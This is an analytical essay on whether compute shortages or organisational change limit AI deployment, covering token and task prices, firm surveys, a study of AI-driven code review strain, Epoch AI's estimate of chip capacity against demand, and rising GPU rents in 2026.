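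Competition can't lower prices indefinitely, because a company can give up its profit margin only once. Du finds that the trend in prices changed in May 2024, when OpenAI offered GPT-4o at $5 per million tokens, against $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14. Companies have continued to compete on price. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* reports that a daily index of token prices was at 97 cents per million on 1 September 2026, and attributes the fall in prices to competition, Chinese open models and lower production costs.

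A shortage can reverse savings on hardware, as it did in 2026, when rents for old H100 chips rose. Distillation may also have limits. Epoch AI suspects that no model below a certain size can be a good general agent, and says heavily distilled models seem more brittle. These models also tend to do better on tests than in real work, so estimates based on tests may exaggerate the savings.

### Why a cheaper token can mean a more expensive task

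If the token price falls by 80% and an agent uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much, because 0.2 × 10 = 2. At the lower price, the task costs more than before only if the agent uses more than five times as many tokens.

The cost of a task can fall even when the price per token rises. Epoch AI compared two models that each solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. The cost fell by about two-thirds, which implies that the price per token had nearly tripled.

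Token counts can also be a misleading measure of cost, because an agent rereads its earlier work at every step and providers charge much less for cached text. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding runs at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model. With the model set to think briefly, cached text made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while the model's output made up under 4% of the tokens but 54% of the cost. An agent that uses ten times as many tokens may therefore cost much less than ten times as much to run.

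Evidence on the price of complete tasks is weaker than evidence on the price of tokens. Zhu tried to measure task prices, but had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens. The results fit either a rise or a fall in task prices, and Zhu withdrew a finding on them that was in an earlier version of the paper. Two other studies, by Gundlach and colleagues and by Emberson and Roodman, do count tokens and find steep price falls, but their tasks are mostly test questions, far shorter than a task that takes an agent an afternoon. According to Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*, the consultancy Gartner expects the cost of running a process with agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite efficiency gains.

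### The cost of the newest abilities

In an essay in Second Thoughts, Steve Newman quotes an objection from Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. Leicht grants that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model might be very cheap in a year, but he expects its successor to cost more than Mythos did. Newman likewise expects that what he now gets for $200 a month should cost $20 in a year, but that he will probably spend more than he does now because he will want the latest models.

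Gundlach and colleagues found that, in the same data, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell while the cost of running the highest-scoring model rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. About half the apparent progress on the science test was associated with higher spending. The share was much smaller in mathematics, where a model that cost 10 cents to test could match the score of one that had cost a dollar to test about three months earlier.

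The increase comes largely from bigger models and longer reasoning, and list prices alone don't show it clearly. Zhu found that the average posted price rose by only about 7% a year. Some new models are cheaper per token than the ones they replace. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs less than Opus 5 and, by Anthropic's account, matches the more powerful Fable 5.1 on many tasks.

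Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued that the problem lies in companies' growing reliance on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Ord thinks this improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but someone has to pay for a longer output every time a model produces one.

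Ord also doubts that more reinforcement learning can replace this spending. According to Epoch AI, he compared two panels of a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100 times more compute to answer mathematics questions raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is about half the first, so matching the first would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) more compute for reinforcement learning.

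His cost figures for agents are also high. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, he puts GPT-5 at about $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks of two hours. He puts o3 at $350 an hour, more than a person would charge, on tasks at the limit of its ability, which it fails half the time.

In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that new abilities can be expensive at first but disputes that they stay expensive. Ord's figures for agents cover only models that were the best available when they came out, so the figures can't show how quickly other models matched them at lower cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. It also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's compute axis, Ord read his slopes from a few points, and a better training method more than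 doubled the slope in another experiment.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the rising cost per task to models taking on longer tasks, which also cost more when people do them. It estimates that, at the task length where a leading model succeeds half the time, using the model costs roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and says this share has not grown. Paying for two attempts to get one success would bring the cost to about 6%, plus the work of checking. This is hard to reconcile with Ord's figure for o3. The two estimates may cover different amounts of spending, since Ord's highest prices come from the point where extra computing barely improves results.

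If Redwood is right, price alone would rarely keep a firm from using an agent that can do the job, though usage limits and waiting lists still could. On the main dispute, Epoch has the better evidence. Several studies support its claim that an existing ability soon gets cheaper, while Ord's 10,000-fold estimate comes from one chart. But customers who need the best model available each year benefit little from this, because their costs can keep rising even as each old model becomes cheap.

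### Growth during the period of limits

Use of AI has grown very fast while providers have limited it. Epoch AI reports that the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, as has the total for all providers, according to the publication Exponential View. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in early 2026, to about $30 billion, though such figures extrapolate from a short period and are not audited. Its spending on compute and infrastructure has also grown, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The ChatGPT Enterprise data suggest that growth has come from new customers as well as heavier use.

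Growth this fast is compatible with a large loss of use. If Anthropic's revenue would have reached $36 billion without the shortage, the company lost a sixth of its potential sales. Providers also tend to impose limits when demand is surging, so limits would probably coincide with fast growth even if they prevented a lot of use.

Growth in tokens may also overstate growth in useful work. If a firm moves a job from a large model to a small one that needs three attempts, its token count may triple while it gets no more done. Agents that reread the same text also inflate the count.

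### Which uses become affordable

The falling-cost argument is strongest for jobs where a fixed standard is good enough. A company that wants to translate product descriptions or sort insurance claims doesn't need a better model each year. If it pays by the token and can switch suppliers, a job that is too expensive today may be affordable next year. Small models also ease the shortage, because a model that needs a fifth of the compute lets the same chips do five times as many jobs.

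Open models are a real alternative for such work. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the best-value models at low and middle prices in November 2025 were open, while closed models had the highest scores. It is less clear how many customers switch. Newman says that heavily discounted Chinese services seem to gain little market share, perhaps because the models do worse in practice than on tests, or because buyers distrust them or haven't heard of them. But Du estimates that DeepSeek alone gained 13% of the market within 18 months. Open models also need chips, so a firm like Juspay, which runs them on its own processors, still has to wait for hardware.

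Work that depends on the newest models is much more exposed to high prices. If a software company's rivals use the best coding agents, a model that matches last year's best at a tenth of the price may not keep it competitive. Such a model may also not be enough for a security team trying to find weaknesses before attackers with newer models do. High prices also affect long agent runs, because the number of tokens they use can grow faster than the price per token falls.

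Subscribers benefit from falling costs only if providers pass the savings on. Cheaper tokens don't automatically raise weekly limits, and Xataka observes that paid allowances seem to run out sooner as new models arrive. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* argues that cheaper abilities guarantee neither lower prices for users nor wider access.

Falling prices could even slow adoption for a while. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing faster than the rate of Moore's Law* asks why anyone would adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one is only weeks or months away. Customers who pay by the token have little reason to wait, because they can start today and switch later. Waiting makes more sense for a firm that must redesign its procedures and retrain its staff around one system, because it may have to repeat much of that work when it switches.

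## The view that organisations, not compute, set the pace

An insurance company that wants AI to draft its claims decisions has to sign a contract with a provider, satisfy its security team, connect the model to its records, train its staff and decide who checks the drafts. Suppose this takes nine months, and the company then waits one more month for computing capacity. Having capacity immediately would shorten the rollout from ten months to nine. If the company could have joined the queue while its lawyers were reading the contract, the wait would not have delayed the rollout at all.

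In general, if the organisational work takes R months and the wait adds W, removing the wait saves a share

W / (R + W)

of the total. Even a four-month wait would account for less than a third of this company's rollout. Cheaper inference would change little either, because it does not shorten a security review.

### Why reorganising takes so long

In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which draws on a paper he wrote with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals start using the products, for instance to make simple apps. Eventually, people adapt what they do to the technology. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, because a model's test scores don't show whether a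 product built on it is useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 paper compares AI with electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and retrained their workers. A later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a "long causal chain" between better models and effects on society. If most of the delay comes late in that chain, improving models faster won't reduce the delay much.

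*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of this position, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that AI must therefore spread as earlier technologies did. Another weakness of the comparison with electricity is that an AI agent can do some of the work of reorganising a firm, such as connecting old databases or writing training material, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory.

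The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, gave compute a larger role in a report of September 2026. According to McKinsey, models improve exponentially while data centres and power plants grow more steadily, and change inside companies is uneven and can take longer still. Chips and computing capacity first held back AI's expansion, followed by electricity and grid connections, according to a summary of the report in The Tribune, an Indian newspaper. Applications, skills and ways of working should matter more from now on. "The tools are here. But the reorganization is not," the report says. It also warns that companies could build more data centres than they need. McKinsey earns fees by helping companies reorganise, so it has a commercial interest in saying that reorganisation is lagging.

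### What firms report

The US Census Bureau has regularly asked a large sample of businesses about AI since September 2023. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that 3.7% used it that month and 5.4% in February 2024. By the autumn of 2025 the share was about 10%. Until then the Bureau had asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to a little under 20%. A bakery that used AI only to write its advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The jump is therefore weak evidence of how fast adoption was growing, and a chart joining the two series would show a surge that didn't happen.

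Under either wording, most American firms said they did not use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that the most common reason was that AI did not apply to the business. Britain's Office for National Statistics (2025), in *Management practices and the adoption of technology and artificial intelligence in UK firms*, reported similar answers for 2023. The most common obstacle was difficulty finding a use for AI, named by 39% of firms, while 21% named cost and 16% named a lack of expertise. Cost in such a survey can include consultants, software and staff time as well as the price of inference.

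These answers support the organisational view on adoption. Anyone can try a chatbot for free, so a firm that sees no use for one is unlikely to start using one just because tokens get cheaper. But both sets of answers predate the spread of agents, which cost far more to run than chatbots.

AI is already common among larger companies. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one part of the business. That is far above the Census figure, partly because more than a third of the respondents worked for organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, while most American firms are small. The table shows how far the organisations that used AI had progressed with it.

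| Stage, as a share of organisations using AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenting | 32% | 22% |
| Running pilots | 30% | 34% |
| Scaling up across the organisation | 38% | 44% |

More than half of the users were still experimenting or running pilots. At organisations with revenues above $1 billion, the share scaling up agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while at smaller ones it stayed at 22%. One in five respondents said that operating costs, including tokens, had limited their organisation's use of AI. That share was similar at large and small organisations, so operating costs probably don't explain why the smaller ones have fallen behind.

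Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, concludes that the limiting factor is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". As evidence, Tinkoff and colleagues compare the other respondents with 92 high performers, who credit AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned some of their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the high-performing group was small, and its members judged their own success. Companies that were already well run may also have found it easier both to redesign their work and to profit from AI.

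Other surveys of businesses rank the obstacles in much the same order. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of about 10,000 people, reported in *Building the AI-powered organization*, 39% to 40% in each region named organisational problems such as managing change, and 24% to 27% named financial constraints. About three in ten named inadequate technology, including old systems. Republic World's *AI Value Will Depend Not Just On Employee Adoption But* describes another McKinsey survey, of 750 employees and leaders, in which 70% felt personally ready to use AI, but only 27% of the leaders thought their organisation was ready for the changes it would require.

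In a survey by the computer maker Dell, 55% of technology managers said security and compliance concerns had slowed or delayed their AI plans, according to TechRadar's *Many firms are still falling behind*. In the same survey, 64% said their systems were not fully ready for AI at scale, a problem that Dell's products are meant to solve.

None of these surveys measures how much delay each obstacle causes. A company may name five problems when one of them causes most of the delay.

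### Idle chips during a shortage

Some companies own or rent more computing power than they use. According to VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of enterprises with AI in production said in September that the GPUs they used sat idle at least half the time. If those companies are slow to deploy AI, a lack of chips is probably not the main reason.

However, the survey had only 102 respondents, some of them consultants to the kind of company it covered, and the 81% covers only those with AI in production. Even if the figure covered all 102 and VentureBeat had picked them at random, the margin of error would be nearly eight percentage points. Respondents may also be guessing how busy their chips are. Only 10% had a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure that their finance department had reviewed, so many companies may not track such things closely.

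A company can also need all its chips at busy times even if they are idle half the time, so the idle time is not necessarily waste. If its chips run at full capacity for eight hours a day, five days a week, they are in use for 40 of the week's 168 hours and idle for the other 76%, but the company could still be short of capacity during those 40 hours.

Cast AI, which sells software for reducing cloud bills, reported much greater waste, with companies using only 5% of the GPU capacity they had set aside, according to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*. In January 2026 Amazon's cloud business nevertheless raised the price of reserving one type of Nvidia chip by 15%, citing supply and demand.

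Hoarding can explain why chips are scarce and idle at the same time. Chips take so long to obtain that companies fear giving up capacity they might not get back, as TechNewsWorld reported from the same research. Suppose 20 companies each hold 100 chips and use 40 of them. Between them they have 1,200 idle chips, yet a new company that needs 100 may still have to wait. The companies' caution makes the shortage worse. Idle chips can therefore result from scarce capacity, as well as from a company being slow to find uses for AI.

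A company's spare chips also don't help a programmer who has reached a usage limit on Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI don't let customers download their most capable models, so a bank can't run them on its own hardware. The bank's chips could relieve the shortage only if an AI developer could use them. Some of the leading developers rent most of their compute from other companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). But a developer that serves millions of people needs large, reliable blocks of capacity, so a few dozen chips that a bank leaves idle at weekends are little use to it.

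### When code outruns the people who check it

Speeding up one part of a company's work can overload the next part. TechTarget's *As AI gets faster, the enterprise bottleneck moves* (2026) lists data, workflows and testing among the places where the delay tends to reappear. Software companies offer the best evidence, because they keep detailed records of each step.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit tokens or the number of users, so the study offers rare evidence of what happens when budgets and usage limits don't hold anyone back. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for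 review before they are added to a program. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so reaching the target took ten months even with unlimited tokens.

To find out where the increase came from, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, with colleagues as a control group. One of their models is

log(y) = α + β₁ · Adopted + β · log(1 + C) + θ · Post,

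where y is the developer's pull requests in a month and α is that developer's usual level. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer uses AI and 0 otherwise, C is the number of lines the developer has written with AI up to the month before, and "Post" marks the months after the chief technology officer's announcement. At the level of use in April 2026, the three effects add up to

0.14 (starting to use AI) + 0.45 (accumulated use) − 0.05 (announcement) = 0.54,

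which means about 1.7 times the earlier output, since e^0.54 ≈ 1.72. A stricter version, which compares developers only within the same month, gives 1.46 times. In both versions most of the gain came with accumulated use, and getting access to the tools contributed much less. The result is not proof that practice caused the gain, because productive developers also build up AI-written code faster. Better models came out over the same months too, and the study could not separate their effect.

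The added code soon exceeded what reviewers could handle. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. After their first human review, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer to be approved than comparable ones written without it.

The company kept up by having people check less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, but that measure can miss faults that surface months later.

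Companies disagree about whether this is a sensible way to remove the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to the gains expected from AI, and another that wants people to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM forbids human review in the instructions it gives its agents. The length of the organisational stage therefore depends partly on how much checking a company will give up.

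Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether extra code becomes finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

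| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to work that people still have to do at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up only poorly for a lack of the other. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, shows how strong the effect is. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that goes into turning it into finished software, and let output be

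Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, so the first doubling provides about four-fifths of the possible gain.

Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps were released in several large app stores, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The added apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could provide much of the benefit to businesses.

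Both studies are better evidence about the benefits of AI than about its use. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers struggled to keep up, but developers still came to use about 20 times as much AI, measured by spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. A company with a tighter budget might have asked what it was getting for the money, since spending per pull request had risen more than tenfold.

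### How cost and organisation affect each other

The insurance company in the first example spent nine months on organisational work, but some of that time may depend on the price of inference. Suppose contracts and security take three of the nine months, and trials to find out which claims the model can handle take the other six. Each trial uses $6,000 of inference and the budget is $6,000 a month, so the company runs one trial a month. If the price falls by two-thirds, it can run three trials a month and finish all six in two months. The rollout then takes six months instead of ten, a saving of four months, compared with the one month it would save by getting capacity immediately.

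This reply to the organisational view works only if money is what limits the trials. If the same four employees have to run and assess every trial, cheaper tokens will save little time. A company can also learn a lot from small trials on old claims, and these may cost very little.

He and colleagues found that output rose with developers' accumulated use of AI, which gives the reply some support, since a usage limit or a high price would have slowed that accumulation. But the estimated effect is small for moderate differences in use. With β at 0.041, a developer with half as much accumulated AI-written code would produce only about 3% fewer pull requests, and one with a tenth as much about 9% fewer. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they depend on the form of the equation and treat an association as an effect.

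Cheaper inference can also make it affordable to use AI for some of the human work that slows a rollout. When the software company handed most of its code review to AI, it eased a shortage of reviewers' time but spent more on tokens. A company with little compute to spare would have found that harder. As models become able to do more of the checking, testing and connecting of systems, the cost of running them may have a greater effect on how fast organisations change.

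Companies that already use AI heavily also face different limits from those that haven't started using it. A firm that doesn't use AI can't reach a usage limit, so surveys of non-users will always make compute look unimportant. Among AI users, Tinkoff and colleagues found that high performers were about three times as likely as others to say that costs had limited their use of coding agents. For other tools, the two groups were about equally likely to say so. In VentureBeat's survey, the share of companies that considered token prices when choosing infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September.

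Whether organisations or compute matter more therefore depends on whether deployment is measured by how many firms use AI or by how much they use in total. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 80 don't use AI, 15 use a million tokens a month each and five use 100 million each, for a total of 515 million. If better training persuades 15 of the non-users to become light users, adoption rises from 20% to 35% but total use grows by only about 3%. If high prices or their own spending caps lead the five heavy users to cut back by a tenth, total use falls by nearly 10% and adoption doesn't change.

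## Whether demand is outrunning the capacity to run models

Heavy users account for most AI use, so how much a shortage reduces total use depends on whether chip supply can keep up with their demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the newest chips could produce, compared the result with rough measures of demand, and concluded that a shortage was probably near. Epoch published its calculation, so outsiders can check each step. Most other evidence comes from companies that sell computing power or AI services.

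### What the installed chips could produce

Epoch imagined that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 3.4 million, were running one open model, Kimi K2.6. These Blackwell-generation chips work in racks of 72. In the simplest case, each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer.

The model processes the whole prompt at once. A GB200 rack takes about one millisecond per user to do the calculations. It also takes 0.9 milliseconds to load the model's trillion parameters from memory, at half a byte each, however many users it serves together. With more than one user, the calculations take longer than the loading, so calculating speed limits how fast the rack can process prompts.

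Writing is slower because the model produces one token at a time. The rack must reload the parameters for every token, which takes a total of 868 milliseconds for a 1,000-token answer. It also fetches stored data about each user's conversation, which takes another half a millisecond per user. The calculations take only about half a millisecond per user, so the speed of moving data limits how fast the model writes.

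A provider can overlap the two stages. While the processors wait for the data they need to write one group's answers, they can start reading the next group's prompts. The time for a group of B users is then the longer of the total calculating time and the total time for moving data, in milliseconds:

t = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B).

Most of the time a rack spends moving data is the same whether it serves one user or hundreds, so it produces far more output when many people share it.

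| Users served together | Time to finish all their answers | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | about 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | about 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | about 667,000 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 seconds | about 667,000 |

Beyond 869 users, calculation becomes the limit, and adding more users only makes everyone wait longer. Erdil's simpler formula gives the same pattern. A provider whose racks are full therefore can't meet peak demand by adding users to each rack. The same racks may have spare capacity at night, so the daily average of spare capacity overstates what customers can get at peak hours.

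Longer prompts take more calculation, so a rack reaches capacity with fewer users. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the turning point falls from 869 users to 130. Epoch also accounted for a technique in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together. This can increase output by 60% to 100%, but only when moving data is the bottleneck.

Real machines produce less than such formulas predict. Epoch compared its predictions with 111 test runs in a SemiAnalysis database of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. On average the formulas predicted five times the measured output, though the error was smaller for the most productive setups. The predictions fit the tests best when Epoch assumed that chips reach 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and lose five milliseconds on each token. These assumptions cut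 the estimate for a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. That estimate is still an extrapolation, because the most productive tests used far fewer than the 72 chips in a full rack.

There were about 27,000 GB200 racks. At 400,000 tokens a second each, they could generate about 11 billion tokens a second. The 21,000 GB300 racks bring the total to roughly 20 billion. That total falls to 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical of coding agents, and to 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

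### What customers might want

Nobody knows how many tokens customers would use at today's prices if there were no shortage, so Epoch used rough substitutes. Google said it processed 1.2 billion tokens a second, and Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Google's figure very likely includes the tokens its models read as well as those they write, and the worldwide total probably does too. By this measure, capacity was well above use. If models read eight tokens for each one they write, the worldwide total includes about 560 million written tokens a second, compared with a capacity of 20 billion. At 128 to one, it includes about 39 million, compared with a capacity of 500 million.

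For its higher estimates, Epoch assumed that programmers everywhere would use AI as much as those at the largest technology companies. There are about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. Meta used about one million written tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million written tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, 14 million programmers would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

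The upper figure is hard to accept as demand at current prices. If 14 million programmers each spent $300 a day, they would spend more than $1 trillion in a 250-day working year. Apple's $300 is also a maximum, and most engineers with that allowance probably spend less. The lower figure is more believable because it comes from actual use, though few employers can afford to spend as much as Meta. Both figures exclude demand from people who aren't programmers.

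### When demand would overtake capacity

The combined calculating speed of the world's AI chips is growing about 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold. Epoch found that capacity for a fixed model and prompt length grows at close to the slower rate. Demand, measured by tokens processed, has grown about tenfold a year. If capacity is S today and demand is D, then after t years they will be S × 3.4ᵗ and D × 10ᵗ. They are equal when

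t = ln(S/D) / ln(10/3.4).

The table gives the result in years from about the start of 2026.

| Capacity (tokens per second) | Demand of 0.2 billion | Demand of 2 billion | Demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion (short prompts) | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 billion (typical coding agents) | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 billion (very long prompts) | 0.8 | already past | already past |

Epoch's figures support the claim that demand is catching up with capacity, but depending on the starting figures, the shortage began before 2026 or won't begin until 2030. A twofold error in either starting figure moves the date by about eight months, and the growth rates matter even more. If demand grew fivefold a year, it would take almost three years to catch up in the middle case, instead of one. If it grew no faster than 3.4-fold a year, it would never catch up.

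Capacity for work with long prompts would run short first. But agents and chatbots use the same chips, so companies that need more capacity for agents can bid up the price of computing for everyone.

### How the assumptions change the date

Epoch counted only GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It also didn't account for installation time or research use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that buyers had acquired the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were operating if installation took three months. Companies also use many chips for research, and if the 60% share that Heim cited for AI companies applied to all chips, only 40% would be left to serve customers.

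Kimi K2.6 is also cheaper to run than the models that many customers want. Its output sold for $4 per million tokens when GPT-5.5's sold for $30. Epoch guessed that half of OpenAI's price was profit and that Kimi's was close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 nearly four times as expensive to serve. The formula shows how much each of these changes would move the crossing.

| Change to the estimate | Capacity multiplied by | Crossing moves |
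|---|---|---|
| Count all AI chips | 2.5 | 10 months later |
| Leave out chips still awaiting installation | 0.8 | 2 to 3 months earlier |
| Set aside 60% for research | 0.4 | 10 months earlier |
| Use a model that costs 3.75 times as much to run | 0.27 | 15 months earlier |

Together, the four changes would bring forward the date when demand overtakes capacity by about 17 months, to the summer of 2025 in the middle case. Every multiplier is rough, and the last rests on a guess about profit margins. But they show that a shortage in early 2026 is compatible with Epoch's figures, even though total tokens looked small beside the theoretical capacity.

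The tenfold growth in demand is just as uncertain. Token counts mix large and small models, and a short summary at the top of a Google search takes far less computing than an agent's work on a large program. If small models account for most of the growth, demand for large ones has grown less than tenfold. Prices also fell over the period, so some of the growth came from customers using more because it was cheaper. But agents use longer prompts, which increases the computing needed for each token they write.

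The tokens that companies report are the ones they managed to serve. If output grew tenfold in a year while chip capacity grew 3.4-fold, providers must have made up the difference with more efficient models, better software or fuller use of their chips. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the cost of answering science questions to more efficient models. If that applied to all uses, capacity for work of a fixed standard would grow nearly 11-fold a year (3.4 × 3.2), slightly faster than demand. But better models attract new uses, and customers who insist on the latest model benefit less from the savings.

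Epoch's calculation also treats the world's chips as a single pool, but they belong to many companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of working AI capacity at the end of 2025. The five best-supplied AI developers, which include Google and Meta, probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. Anthropic could therefore run short of capacity even if the world had enough.

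### What chip rents show

If capacity stays ahead of demand, the rent for a given chip should fall as better chips arrive. Rents did fall in the first quarter of 2026. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses data from the firm Ornn, puts rents for the H100 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, at up to 23% below their January level. Rents then rose. In *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, Tunguz (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Blackwell chips rented for $4.08 an hour in April, up from $2.75 two months earlier.

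Rents kept rising into the autumn, and by October they were 160% higher than in January for the H200, 120% higher for the B200 and 35% higher for the H100, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 rented for more than in January. These figures also come from Ornn, via the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Russian article gives different increases from the same data, 143% for the H200 and 54% for the H100. It may mix up two baselines, because Andreessen Horowitz also compared rents with what they would have been if the chips had lost value steadily over six years.

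The direction of rents is more certain than their level. In mid-October the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of completed deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing an old deal with a new advertisement could therefore show a 29% rise even if rents had not changed. S&P Global Energy has since begun publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips, which should make comparisons easier.

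Rents for two important chips more than doubled in a year when the supply of computing power grew about threefold, which is good evidence that demand at the old prices grew faster than supply. AI did not necessarily become more expensive for every customer. If renting a B200 costs 2.2 times as much but a more efficient model needs only a third of the chip time, the same work costs about a quarter less than before. In that case, the shortage would have cancelled most of the saving from the more efficient model.

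Rents also reflect demand for training. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out AI chips, said in November that large, complete clusters suitable for training were getting more expensive while groups of fewer than about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026). Customers can run many models on small groups of chips, so a shortage for training can worsen while a shortage for everyday use eases. But Musk was explaining why SpaceX had just cut its prices, and he had an obvious interest in denying that demand was weak.

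Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX had cut its hourly rate for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 to between $10 and $12. SpaceX was also looking for a new customer for about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic reportedly did not plan to renew its lease. It offered the H200s from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with $6.53 in recent deals. The claims about the price cut and the lease both come from a SemiAnalysis note, and neither SpaceX nor Anthropic had confirmed the lease claim. Musk said Anthropic was likely to rent more capacity.

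Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, treats SpaceX's price cuts as an early sign of a glut. He adds that new limits on Chinese companies' access to Nvidia chips in South-East Asia may free capacity for American ones. According to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), New Street Research, an investment research firm, thought SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to those that Anthropic and Google already paid.

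Other prices from the same week suggest at most a slight easing. The B200's rental price rose by 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while the newer B300's fell by 5.7% to $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The B200 figure is more than double April's $4.08, though the two may come from different indexes. A glut should push rents down at many suppliers, but by late November only one had made clear cuts.

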